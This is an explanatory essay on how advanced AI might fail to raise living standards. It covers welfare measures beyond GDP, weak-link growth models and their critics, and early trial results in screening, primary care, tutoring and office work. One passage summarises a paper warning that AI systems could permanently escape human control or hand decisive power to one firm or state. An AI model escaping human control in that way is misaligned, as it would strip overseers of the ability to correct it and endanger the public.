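# How societies could fail to make progress in an age of advanced AI, and how to weigh the dangers against the benefits

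## What progress means and how it can fail

Progress means lasting gains in welfare, or how well people live, and the ability to keep making them. Welfare includes health, length of life, consumption, freedom and security. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI), meaning computer systems that can do much of the mental work people now do, could add to progress through new medicines, cheaper services and faster research. It could also add less than its builders expect, or leave people worse off than they would have been without it. A failure mode is a specific mechanism by which AI leaves progress lower than it would otherwise have been. Some failure modes are disasters, while in others a country has excellent AI but gains little from it.

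The second half of the definition, the ability to keep making progress, is important but easy to overlook. A society that grew rich for thirty years while punishing anyone who pointed out its errors would look successful in the statistics until the damage showed.

### Measures that can move apart

Gross domestic product (GDP) per person is the market value of what a country produces divided by its population, and it is the usual stand-in for living standards. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labour and capital. It rises when the same workers and machines produce more than before, which economists usually attribute to technical improvement. Healthy life expectancy is the number of years a newborn could expect to live in good health if today's rates of illness and death held. Broader welfare indices combine several such quantities.

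These measures diverge because each leaves something out. The economist Simon Kuznets warned the US Congress in 1934 that national income is a poor guide to a nation's welfare, as *Measuring Social Well Being in The Big Data Era* (2015) notes. GDP omits unpaid work. City Journal's *Yes, GDP Is Flawed, but in Which Direction?* (2026) repeats the old example that GDP falls when a man marries his maid and she does the same chores unpaid. TFP has the same gaps, since output is its numerator. A hospital that sends out the same bills with half the clerks raises TFP but leaves its patients no healthier. Longer life barely registers in either measure. GDP includes the surgeon's fee but not the value of the years the patient gains. *The Value of Health and Longevity* estimates that American gains in life expectancy between 1970 and 2000 were worth about $3.2 trillion a year, half of it from progress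 against heart disease.

Economic statistics can also understate progress. City Journal reports on two MIT researchers who used AI to read nearly a century of Sears catalogues and concluded that much apparent inflation reflected better goods. Standard price indices imply that American consumption of goods grew 10.3-fold between 1900 and 1990, but the researchers' correction for quality raises that to 39-fold.

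GDP per person is still a useful measure. The World Economic Forum's *GDP isn't dead as a measure of well-being just yet. Here's why* (2018) updated an index that the economists Charles Jones and Peter Klenow had built from consumption, leisure, inequality and life expectancy, and found that income per person still captured the main component of well-being. But a correlation across past economies gives little assurance about how well people will live in economies with advanced AI. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that two economies with similar technical capabilities could differ radically in how well their people live, depending on factors such as who owns the machines and what happens to people whose work disappears.

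### Lifetime well-being and the price of risk

*When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) proposes a measure that does not count goods. It starts with the banker Nathan Rothschild, the richest person in the world in the 1830s, who died at 58 of an infection that $10 of antibiotics could probably cure today. His fortune could not buy a drug that did not exist, and more of the goods that did exist, such as a sixteenth carriage, would have added almost nothing to his life.

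Their raw material is the value of a statistical life (VSL): what people will give up for a small reduction in their risk of death, scaled up to one whole life. If workers want an extra $1,000 a year to take a job that kills one more worker in 10,000, the VSL is $10 million, in the example that Faster, Please!'s *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI* gives. The derivation from there is short. A person who dies loses all their remaining lifetime utility, W, where utility is the economist's term for how good life is to the person living it. Dividing W by u′, the utility of one extra dollar of spending, turns that loss into dollars:

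VSL = W / u′, and so W = VSL × u′

Nobody can observe u′ directly. Its growth rate, though, shows up in saving. People save until a dollar spent now is worth as much to them as a dollar plus interest spent later, which implies that u′ changes at the rate ρ − i, where ρ is the rate at which they discount the future and i is the interest rate. Hence:

growth of W = growth of VSL + ρ − i

The method uses nominal dollars, so it needs no price index and avoids the disputes over how such an index should account for quality changes and new goods.

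Trammell and Jones put growth in the value of a statistical life (VSL) in the United States from 1940 to 2024 at 6.0 percent a year, the discount rate at 1 percent and the interest rate at 4.7 percent. Adding the first two rates and subtracting the third gives growth in lifetime utility of 2.3 percent a year, or roughly a sevenfold rise over the period. A second version, which assumes that the VSL tracks income, gives about a fivefold rise. The conventional method, which applies a fixed utility function to consumption growth, gives roughly a doubling.

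A toy economy helps explain why GDP can be such a misleading measure of progress. It produces food, where productivity grows 5 percent a year, and string quartets, where it grows 1 percent. As people have enough food, they spend more on music, and GDP growth falls from 5 percent towards 1 percent. If nobody had invented the string quartet, GDP would have kept growing at 5 percent forever, but people would have been worse off.

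The American estimate is fragile. If the correct interest rate is 4 points above the Treasury-bill rate, the same formula implies that lifetime utility has fallen by more than half since 1940. Estimated growth is also oddly uneven, at 10.1 percent a year in the 1940s but -0.5 percent a year from 1980 to 2024. Some of this may come from combining different data, since the figures up to 1980 describe young men and the 2024 figure is a government number for everybody. Trammell, in *Utility Growth and the VSL*, doubts that joining the two teaches us much. He also lists other possible explanations for the fast rise: people may have come to dread death more as belief in heaven faded, or they may once have underestimated how dangerous their jobs were. The method is therefore useful as a warning of how much GDP might miss in a period full of new goods, which is what optimists expect of AI, but not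 as a yearly measure of welfare. It also values only the remaining lives of people who are alive to make the choices, so it hardly counts harm to later generations.

### From capability to correction

For better AI to lead to better lives, AI systems must become more capable, people must use them, that use must increase output, and the output must improve welfare. Society must then remain able to find and correct mistakes. Any of these steps can fail even when the earlier ones succeed.

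AI systems can be less capable than they appear. Carl Benedikt Frey, an economic historian, recounts in McKinsey's *What the history of progress and innovation tells us about disruption* how amateurs with ordinary laptops beat the best Go programs in 2023 by using tactics that had not appeared in the programs' training. Capable technology can also go unused. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, counts nuclear power and supersonic flight in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) among advances that worked technically but were held back by regulation or misplaced fear. Even when a technology is used, it may add little to output. Frey told Marr (2025), in *AI And The End Of Progress?*, that if AI means slightly faster email and spreadsheets and easier travel booking, it will not rank with electricity. One reason for such small gains is weak links, which are necessary tasks that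 limit total output however well the other tasks go.

Higher output does not always make people better off. *GAGI* (2026) proposes an index that multiplies GDP per person by one minus the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same income) to 1 (one person has all of it), and then adjusts for prices. If GDP per person rises 10 percent at constant prices while the Gini coefficient goes from 0.40 to 0.50, the index falls by about 8 percent.

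Even a society that is doing well can lose the ability to notice its errors. When the lexicographer Wang Xihou set out to reform the dictionaries in 18th-century China, the state executed him in public and enslaved his sons and 21 other relatives (Gilder, 2026, *Freedom and the Future*, retold from Frey's book). This probably discouraged others from proposing corrections. In the extreme case, called lock-in, beliefs, values or institutions become very hard to change even when they are mistaken.

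### What counts as a failure

AI's effect on progress should be judged against what would have happened without it. Suppose company founders promise that living standards will grow 10 percent a year with AI, and they grow 3 percent, when they would have grown 2 percent without it. Growth falls far short of the promise, but AI has still added a percentage point a year, which compounds into a large gain. If living standards instead grow 1 percent a year with AI, people lose a percentage point of growth a year. Comparing growth with zero would miss this loss, because living standards are still rising.

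Measuring progress against what would otherwise have happened requires naming the alternative, which might be no AI, slower AI, or the same AI under better rules. If AI raises growth to 3 percent but better rules would have brought 4 percent, the result is a gain over having no AI and a loss compared with a choice that was open at the time. No one can observe the alternative, so estimates of it rest on models or on comparisons with other places and periods. A fair amount of the disagreement about AI is about what would have happened under that alternative.

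When deciding what to do about a failure, it also helps to know whether people can reverse the harm and whether the harm comes from using AI or from holding it back.

| | Harm from using AI | Harm from holding AI back |
|---|---|---|
| People can reverse it | Firms buy tools that do not pay, then drop them | A bad rule delays a useful product until a legislature repeals it |
| People cannot reverse it | An accident or attack kills a large share of humanity | Patients die before a delayed treatment reaches them |

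Reversibility matters because it lets people learn by trying. When the United States banned alcohol in 1920, it closed the saloons where tinkerers and independent inventors met. Jewell notes in *Book Review* that patenting dropped, and Frey told McKinsey that people needed many years to rebuild those networks. The ban did harm, but the harm was recoverable. It also matters whether a failure comes from use or from restraint, because the remedies conflict. Caution that prevents an accident may also delay a cure.

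People forget the bottom right cell. When a treatment arrives late, society recovers from the delay, but some patients have already died waiting. These losses can be large. *The Value of Health and Longevity* estimates that a permanent 1 percent cut in cancer mortality would be worth nearly $500 billion to present and future Americans. Some failures also fit more than one cell. For example, concentrated ownership of AI is reversible in law, but perhaps not in practice if the owners help write the law.

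### Progress has stopped before

Stagnation was the norm for most of human history. In *How Progress Ends*, Frey argues that some societies flourished and then stalled because finding new technologies and scaling up known ones need different institutions. Finding them takes many people trying different things with different backers, while scaling takes hierarchy and coordination. A country that is good only at scaling can grow fast for decades and then stall when a new technology comes along.

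Imperial China had cast iron and printing long before Europe did, as Publishers Weekly's *How Progress Ends* points out. Econlib, quoting a review of Johan Norberg's *Peak Human*, says that Song China had movable type in the 1040s, a capital with 65 times the population of London in the 1100s, and the richest economy in the world by 1200. But no industrial revolution followed. Frey told McKinsey that most Song innovations aided the state. Officials used soil maps to set taxes, for instance. The bureaucracy was also the most lucrative career open to a clever person, so a Chinese Galileo would probably have joined it. European dissenters could move to another country, as the Huguenots did when Louis XIV outlawed Protestantism, taking their skills to England, Germany, Switzerland and the Netherlands. Thinkers in China had no such option, and the later Ming dynasty ended free movement even within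 the country.

The Soviet Union rose and stalled within a single lifetime. It put the first satellite and the first human into orbit, and it grew by pouring resources into industries that others had already invented, but it stalled once the computer arrived. *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (Frey, 2025) contrasts Zelenograd, the centrally run Soviet electronics centre, with Silicon Valley, where no single person or office could block a project. A Soviet aircraft engineer whom the army turned down had only a few other offices to try, and if they also refused, the project ended. When Bessemer Ventures turned Google down in 1999, other investors funded it.

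Critics dispute both Frey's facts and his explanation. Gilder objects that Soviet growth figures consist mostly of party claims, and that much of the output did not meet people's needs, including decent housing and food. If he is right, there was less progress to stop than Frey supposes, because the Soviet economy had already failed to turn output into welfare. Jewell disputes the explanation, pointing out that Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, did its pioneering work inside a regulated monopoly, and that national telephone monopolies in Europe and Asia pioneered digital switching. These examples count against any simple link between centralisation and stagnation, but they don't cast doubt on whether the two stalls happened. The stalls show that progress can stop, though two cases are too few to show how often it does.

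### A trend, a promise and a warning

AI capability is rising quickly. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its systems completed 26 percent of its internal AI research and development with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 percent in March, according to the Greek news report *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (InfoCom, 2026). The figure is self-reported and covers only one laboratory, so it is better evidence of AI's value to AI developers than of its value to anyone else.

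The most prominent promise comes from Amodei, who predicts that AI will compress the progress human biologists would have made over the next 50 to 100 years into 5 to 10. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025) quote the prediction in *AI in Science* and place it clearly towards the optimistic end of opinion. The 5 to 10 years begin only once "powerful AI" exists, a condition that is easily overlooked. By "powerful AI", Amodei means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies. He assumes that everything goes right, and even then he expects the fixed speed of cells, animals and clinical trials to slow progress at first. In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he calls it deeply unclear whether existing social and political systems are mature enough for such power.

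An equally prominent warning also starts from machines that do research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has more than 20 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They fear that AI systems could take over AI research and build more capable successors, which would speed up the research further, until years of progress in AI fit into months or less. According to InfoCom, the dangers they name are capabilities that outrun society's ability to adapt, systems that permanently escape human control, and a small lead that grows into decisive power for one company or state. They acknowledge that hardware limits, the difficulty of fully automating research, or diminishing returns to research could slow or prevent this process.

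## Why rapid AI advances may raise living standards slowly

American income per person has grown about 2 percent a year for 150 years. Electric light, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet all arrived in that time, and apparently none of them changed the long-run rate. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) treats computing as a precedent for AI. A desktop computer now gives its owner about 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, without making the owner proportionally more productive.

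Growth may have held steady at 2 percent because even great inventions don't raise it much, or because it would have fallen without them. Jones calls the second possibility pessimistic but takes it seriously. If it is right, AI that merely kept growth at 2 percent would still be a gain.

Slow adoption explains some of the delay. The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as the main source of power in the American economy until 1920, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* A second reason for delay, which economists have been trying to measure for the past few years, would remain even if every firm adopted AI tomorrow.

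Economists' early estimates for AI looked only a decade ahead. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) recounts the best-known exchange. In 2024, Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and got 0.7 points. Over ten years, those figures compound to less than 1 percent and about 7 percent. Both estimates are now mostly outdated because they rest on what economists knew about AI in the first half of 2024. Jones and Tonetti's own model covers a much longer period and lets automation spread from task to task.

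### How weak links limit output

In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger exploded because rubber seals called O-rings had turned brittle in the cold. The flight would have failed even if every other part had worked perfectly. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer based a theory of economic development on this idea. Jones and Tonetti apply it to a whole economy, where the O-rings are the tasks that machines still do badly or not at all.

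Total output in their model combines many tasks, such as tilling the soil and planting seed in agriculture. People and machines are perfect substitutes within each task, so a firm uses whichever is cheaper. But it is hard to substitute one task for another. For example, a farm that plants no seed will grow nothing, however much soil it tills.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, expresses how hard it is. Suppose one task becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to another. With σ at 0.3, buyers shift towards it by only about 3 percent, so they end up spending a smaller share of their money on it. Whenever σ is below 1, every task is essential. In symbols, leaving aside a general productivity term that multiplies everything:

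Y = (α₁Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + α₂Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, Y₁ is how much of the first task gets done, and α₁ is a weight for how important that task is. The formula raises the quantity of each task to a power, adds up the weighted results, and then undoes the power. The weak links arise when σ is below 1, because the inner power is then negative. A huge quantity raised to a negative power is close to zero, so a task that machines do in huge quantities adds almost nothing to the sum, and total output depends mostly on the scarce tasks.

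With two tasks, σ = 0.5 and both weights equal to 1, the formula becomes Y = 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂). If Y₁ and Y₂ are both 10, output is 5. If the first task improves tenfold, to 100, output rises to 9.1. Even if the first task became infinitely productive, output would reach only 10, the level of the unimproved task, so the first tenfold improvement provides most of the possible gain.

In work on AI, the idea that growth might depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve" goes back to *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017). The paper took the idea from William Baumol's "cost disease", the tendency of slowly improving activities to absorb a growing share of spending. One example is the string quartets that dragged down GDP growth in Trammell and Jones's toy economy.

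Whether σ is below 1 is an empirical question, and Jones and Tonetti choose 0.3 for two reasons. The first is past estimates of how easily capital as a whole replaces labour as a whole. A review of many such studies favours 0.3, while recent papers find values between 0.4 and 0.7. In the model these numbers are upper limits on σ, because they include the extra flexibility that firms gain by automating new tasks. The second is the history of computers. The share of business income that goes to owners of computing equipment rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom, then fell to 3.0 percent, even as computing power grew rapidly. The model predicts such a fall if σ is below 1, because people then spend a shrinking share on whatever becomes abundant.

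This is reasonable evidence about past machines, but AI may differ. *AI and Scale* (2026) studies computer vision and finds that the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI starts above 1 and later drops below it. This elasticity differs from σ, which compares tasks, but the finding suggests that substituting AI for labour may get harder even where it is easy at first.

### What perfect AI would add

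The model provides a simple way to calculate how much richer a country would be if machines did some share of its work with infinite productivity.

Divide the tasks into those that machines will perfect and those that stay as they are. Let s be the share of total spending that now goes to the first group. In a competitive economy each group's share of the sum inside the formula equals its share of spending. The perfected tasks therefore account for s of the sum and the rest for 1 − s. Infinite productivity sends the first part to zero, which leaves:

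(new Y)^((σ−1)/σ) = (1 − s) × (old Y)^((σ−1)/σ)

Undoing the power on both sides gives the gain:

new Y / old Y = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software accounts for about 2 percent of American GDP. For cognitive work, Jones and Tonetti note that about two thirds of GDP goes to labour and suppose that AI perfects half of that labour, so the affected share of GDP, s, is one third.

| Increase in GDP | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
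|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect software (s = 2%) | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| Perfect cognitive work (s = one third) | 19% | 50% | 238% |

(Jones and Tonetti print 18 percent for the 19 percent entry, which looks like a rounding error.) At σ = 1 the gain would be infinite in both rows. So two people could agree completely about what AI can do, yet one could expect it to add a fifth to GDP and the other could expect it to more than triple GDP, only because they disagree about how well abundant thinking makes up for the scarcity of everything else.

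The published version of Jones's essay includes a similar exercise with a larger share. Replacing half of all economic inputs would raise GDP by 19 percent, according to Conversable Economist, a blog by the journal's managing editor. The formula gives that figure at σ = 0.2, and the match with the table is a coincidence.

The exercise may understate the gains in two ways. First, the software row covers only the tasks that software does today. If cheap programming lets firms automate accounting or warehouse work as well, s grows and the 2 percent figure no longer applies. Second, the exercise holds the output of all other tasks fixed, although displaced workers would look for other work. If all the cognitive workers moved to the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, labour on those tasks would double and, with σ at 0.3, the gain would be about 48 percent instead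 of 19. That assumption is generous, since many programmers would make poor electricians, but the weak-link argument holds even at 48 percent, which is a modest gain from infinite productivity in a third of the economy.

### How much past growth came from automation

If improving a fixed set of tasks yields so little, past growth must have largely had another source. Jones and Tonetti argue that it came from automating more and more tasks.

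Their explanation has a twist. A firm switches a task from people to machines when the two cost the same, so at the moment of switching nothing is gained. The benefit comes afterwards, because the task now improves at the pace of machines. Their accounting equation is:

TFP growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement)

In American private business, TFP grew 1.2 percent a year from 1950 to 2023, and capital's share averaged 0.35. One paper estimates that baseline growth, which combines human improvement at given tasks with all other sources, was −0.1 percent a year, and finds that machines improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. The paper argues that the low human figure is plausible because today's college graduate is probably not much better than one from 1950 at writing an essay or inverting a matrix without a computer.

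They then imagine that automation had stopped in 1950. Machines keep improving, but only at the tasks they already did. Those tasks become so cheap that they account for almost none of the economy's spending, so further improvement in them has almost no effect on growth. In this scenario, the country loses 87 percent of its actual TFP growth. The loss is smaller in industries where automation stops only in 1987, at 57 percent for motor vehicles and 50 percent for retail.

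The accounting requires an estimate of how many tasks machines performed in each decade. No statistical agency collects this figure, so Jones and Tonetti got theirs from ChatGPT. They asked its Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge what fraction of each task machines did in given years. Its answers put the automated share of private business tasks at about one third in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. In the January draft, Jones and Tonetti called this step the key "weak link" in their results, and the results have since changed. In that draft, the freeze eliminated essentially all TFP growth, and machines improved at least 5 percentage points a year faster than people across industries. The March draft lowered that minimum to 3 points.

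The result depends more on the automation data than on σ. The share of lost growth is 57 percent at σ = 0.1 and 134 percent at σ = 0.5 (a figure above 100 means that productivity would have fallen), and both support the claim that automation drove most growth. But if tasks moved to machines at only half the speed that ChatGPT estimated, the advantage of machines over people shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and baseline growth can explain almost all of TFP growth by itself. The 87 percent is therefore about as reliable as ChatGPT's estimates of past automation. It might be roughly right, but it is weak evidence until someone checks it against independent data.

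### Two simulated futures

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti model an economy that produces ideas as well as goods. New ideas make machines better, better machines take over more tasks, output rises, and some of that output pays for research. They call this loop a flywheel, and weak links slow it.

They run the model at two speeds. In the slow calibration, machines continue to improve 3.6 points a year faster than people. In the fast one, machines across the whole economy improve as quickly as they have in computer manufacturing, 9.5 points a year faster than people. The March results are:

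| | AI continues past patterns | The whole economy improves like computing |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 2% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Growth later | About 2.5% by 2075 | Above 6% by 2030, near 10% by 2040 |
| Outcome | Income 13% above its old trend in 2060 | Infinite income before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people |

Infinite income is a mathematical result that no country will reach. It means that growth in the model accelerates until something outside the model, such as energy or land, stops it. The dates also need care, because the simulations start in 2020 and the fast one begins with growth already at twice the historical American rate. The numbers keep changing too, and by May Jones was showing slides in which the fast case reached 13 percent growth.

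Each calibration has three versions, which differ in what happens to the last human tasks. In one, machines eventually take over every task and growth explodes. In another, 3 percent of tasks always need a person, and growth ends up near 0.5 percent a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at their work, although income by then is far higher than today. In the third, the human share shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. In the slow calibration, the three paths look alike for about 75 years, so nobody could tell from GDP figures in 2070 whether the economy was heading for explosive growth or stagnation.

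What decides between explosion and steady growth in the third version is a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ. Suppose total output rises 1 percent. The extra output pays for research and machines, which in time raise output per person by Φ percent. If Φ is above 1, each round of growth is larger than the last and growth explodes. If it is below 1, growth settles at a steady rate. They offer an approximation:

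Φ ≈ (human improvement + automation rate/(1 − σ)) / output growth

The automation rate is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. It is 1.7 percent in the slow calibration and 4 percent in the fast one. In both, human improvement is 0.5 percent and output growth is 3 percent. The approximation gives about 1 for the slow case and 2 for the fast case, compared with 0.95 and 2.06 in the full model.

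So the slow case is just below the threshold. Setting σ to 0.5 in the approximation, with everything else unchanged, raises Φ to 1.3. The published estimates allow this value of σ, which would turn eventual steady growth into an eventual explosion. Even with Φ at 0.95, growth in the model approaches 19 percent a year in the very long run. The slow calibration therefore supports a long delay but gives little reason to think that growth will stay ordinary forever.

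A long delay may give humanity time to deal with inequality, politics and the risks of AI, according to *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde, 2026), a summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti. Jones adds that harms may arrive sooner than benefits, because damage to a single link can break a chain.

These figures cover only GDP. Conversable Economist suggests that better health could turn out to matter more to people than AI's effect on growth.

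### Could the weak links give way faster?

Critics mostly accept that a scarce essential task would hold back the rest. They doubt that human work will stay scarce for long.

The blogger Peter McCluskey makes the boldest case for faster growth in Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). In the fastest case of a later version of the model, with σ at 0.2, growth reaches 13 percent by 2040, but McCluskey expects at least 30 percent. He thinks σ stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link, and he expects general-purpose robots to reach roughly human level around 2030. Jones and Tonetti list tasks they think will need people for several decades, including comforting a patient with dementia through a confused night and rewiring a renovated building. McCluskey predicts that by about 2030 AI will be more productive than people at any of these tasks that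 growth requires. He also points out that the historical data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from systems that learn many tasks at once.

McCluskey is right that the calibration would miss a recent break in the trend, but his claim about σ goes too far. The formula works the same way whether the scarce input is a nurse or a power station, and he himself expects energy to be a limit after 2030. But the speed at which the scarce input can grow would change, because robots can build power stations faster than people improve at nursing. His forecast therefore depends on the robots, and his evidence about them is thin. He extends a trend in cognitive benchmarks to physical work and cites two research projects on robot dexterity. The time self-driving cars have taken is a reason for doubt. Jones notes that more than 20 years have passed since DARPA, the American military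 research agency, ran its 2005 race for driverless vehicles.

Coey (2026) goes through the model's assumptions one by one in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*. He was responding to the January draft, which had no fast calibration, but most of his points apply to both drafts.

One limitation of the model is that it assumes new ideas improve machines at every task according to a fixed pattern, whereas real firms would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where the profits are largest. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) gives this some theoretical support. In its model, when tasks are complements, firms direct more capital towards the tasks with little data, and automation keeps advancing. But incentives don't guarantee a solution. Many people would already pay well for a machine that could care for an elderly parent, and no one has yet built one.

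Coey also doubts that the parameters of research will stay constant. Jones and Tonetti assume that ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates, and they set the parameter for this, φ, at −2. AI might help scientists find and combine earlier work, which would raise φ. This objection matters in the slow calibration because Φ is proportional to 1/(1 − φ). Raising φ from −2 to −1 multiplies Φ by 1.5, from 0.95 to about 1.4, which is well into the explosive range. Whether AI has this effect is unknown, and Coey himself says the evidence so far is anecdotal.

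His proposal to add "digital workers" to the model seems weaker. A digital worker that does a task in place of a person is a machine doing that task, which the model already includes, so adding digital workers amounts to assuming faster automation. His point about joint work is better. The model has no tasks that people and machines do together, so a better machine never makes an electrician faster at the electrician's own task. If people and machines share many of the bottleneck tasks, better AI could speed up those tasks long before it replaces anyone.

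Automation may also advance less smoothly than the model assumes. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) treats production as a sequence of steps in which AI can run several neighbouring steps without a person in between. A better system might then change little until it can handle one difficult step in the middle of a sequence, and then save a lot of labour at once. A decade of slow progress would therefore be weak evidence that later progress will also be slow.

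### When AI does the research

The case for explosive growth depends most on research. New ideas raise output, but they have always come from people, and a country can't simply manufacture more scientists as it gets richer. If AI can do research, a richer country can buy more computers to run more AI researchers, whose ideas raise output further and pay for still more computers. Chan, Winter and colleagues fear a version of this loop inside AI laboratories. Economists have tried to work out what such feedback would do to the wider economy. *GATE* (2025), for example, models how computing power, algorithms and automation affect growth.

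Research has weak links too. Jones observes that computers invert matrices at lightning speed while people still decide which matrix to invert. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives an upper limit on how much AI can help while some research tasks remain human. If L is the number of human researchers and α is AI capability, which one can think of as the share of research tasks AI can do, then even with unlimited computing power research capacity cannot exceed:

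L × (1/(1 − α))^(1/(1−σ))

If σ is 0.3 and AI does 90 percent of the tasks, researchers can produce at most about 27 times what they could alone. At 99 percent, the limit is about 720 times. The exponent is larger than in the formula for perfect AI because the researchers move to the remaining tasks. The same effect raised the gain from perfect cognitive work from 19 to 48 percent. With multiples this large, weak links seem to be less of an obstacle in a laboratory, where people can change tasks in an afternoon, than in an economy, where a programmer would have to retrain as a nurse.

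*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* concludes that sustained acceleration requires AI to become cheaper to run as well as more capable, so that the number of automated researchers keeps growing, much as a growing population supplied more scientists in the past.

For the economy as a whole, the strongest theoretical reply to Jones and Tonetti comes from Tom Davidson and co-authors. In their model, described in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), advances in one field of technology help others, and growth can explode despite bottlenecks if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. Jones and Tonetti would not really disagree, since growth also explodes in the fast calibration of their own model.

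The main remaining dispute is over the speed of automation, which people can observe, unlike the distant future. Automating half of the tasks that people do now would take about 40 years at the slow calibration's rate of 1.7 percent a year, and about 17 years at the computer industry's 4 percent. McCluskey expects machines to overtake people at nearly everything that matters for growth within about four years. GDP figures would be slow to show who was right, but a count of the care, building and repair work that machines do could show it much sooner, particularly if the count came from a more reliable source than ChatGPT.

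## What AI has delivered so far and where gains are lost

Growth models project decades ahead, but researchers can already measure what AI does for patients, students and office workers. The best trials randomly assign some people to use AI and others to go without, so that enthusiasm for the tool doesn't determine who uses it.

### Benefits in trials

Breast screening provides some of the strongest medical evidence of AI's benefits. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening in which AI decided whether each mammogram needed one reader or two and marked suspicious areas. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* reports that screening with AI caught 80.5 percent of cancers, against 73.8 percent without it, with no rise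 in false alarms. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 percent, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Doctors later found 82 cancers between screening rounds in the AI group and 93 in the other. That difference could easily be chance, so we can safely conclude only that AI support did about as well on this measure with much less work. The results do not yet show whether fewer women die.

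*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports more mixed results from a trial in Kenya. Researchers enrolled 9,691 patients and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who treat patients after a three-year diploma, to work with or without advice from a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots). Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the visits judged that officers with AI recorded better diagnoses and treatment plans. The advice cost 4 cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients with AI and 2.0 percent without. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the AI group did slightly better, but either difference could be due to chance. The plausible range for the adjusted effect of AI is from 13 fewer failures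 per 1,000 patients to one more.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), an earlier study of 39,849 visits to the same chain of clinics, had found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors with a nearly identical tool. One reason for the weaker effect on health may be that only about 2 percent of treatments failed anyway, which left little to improve. Officers also followed the advice fully in only 20 percent of cases, although experts rated 92 percent of a sample of 1,000 urgent warnings as at least mostly safe and appropriate.

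School results vary even more. *Teaching with Gemini* (LearnLM Team, Google and Fab AI, 2026) reports on a trial in 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone, with 1,763 students. For eight weeks, some classrooms used Google's chatbot in half of their weekly lessons while the others continued as usual. The chatbot raised test scores by 0.258 standard deviations, enough to move a typical student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. Google was testing its own product, and its analysis covered 1,423 of the 1,763 students, according to *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026).

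A longer trial by outside researchers found much smaller gains. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two years. Randomly chosen grades practised mathematics on the website Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, which is about what practice on the site achieves without an AI tutor. Students rarely used the tutor, and the median student messaged it in only 17 percent of the exercise sessions in which they made mistakes. The trial therefore provides little evidence of how much the tutor could teach students who did ask it for help. AI tutors can also do harm. In a university trial included in Stanford SCALE's list of education research, access to one lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations.

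In offices, AI has most clearly saved time. Microsoft gave randomly chosen workers at 66 large firms access to Copilot, its AI assistant, for six months. Access cut time spent on email by 1.3 hours a week on average, and regular users saved 3.6 hours, according to *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025). Time in meetings did not change significantly. Workers can answer email faster on their own, but shortening a meeting requires everyone in it to agree. The trial ended in October 2024, and today's tools are far more capable.

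People also use chatbots at home, often for free, and these trials don't measure what they gain from it. In 2025, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Avinash Collis tried to estimate that gain by asking Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The average was $98. Multiplied by 82 million users and 12 months, that comes to roughly $97 billion for 2024, or about a third of one percent of American GDP. Almost none of it appears in GDP, which counts what users pay but not the value they get beyond the price. The estimate is rough because people may not know what they would actually accept.

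### From written code to used software

Software is the best place to see what happens after AI saves someone time, because programmers' tools record each stage of the work. In three randomised trials, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) found that programmers using an early AI assistant completed 26 percent more tasks. Newer tools have larger effects, but mostly on the early stages of the work.

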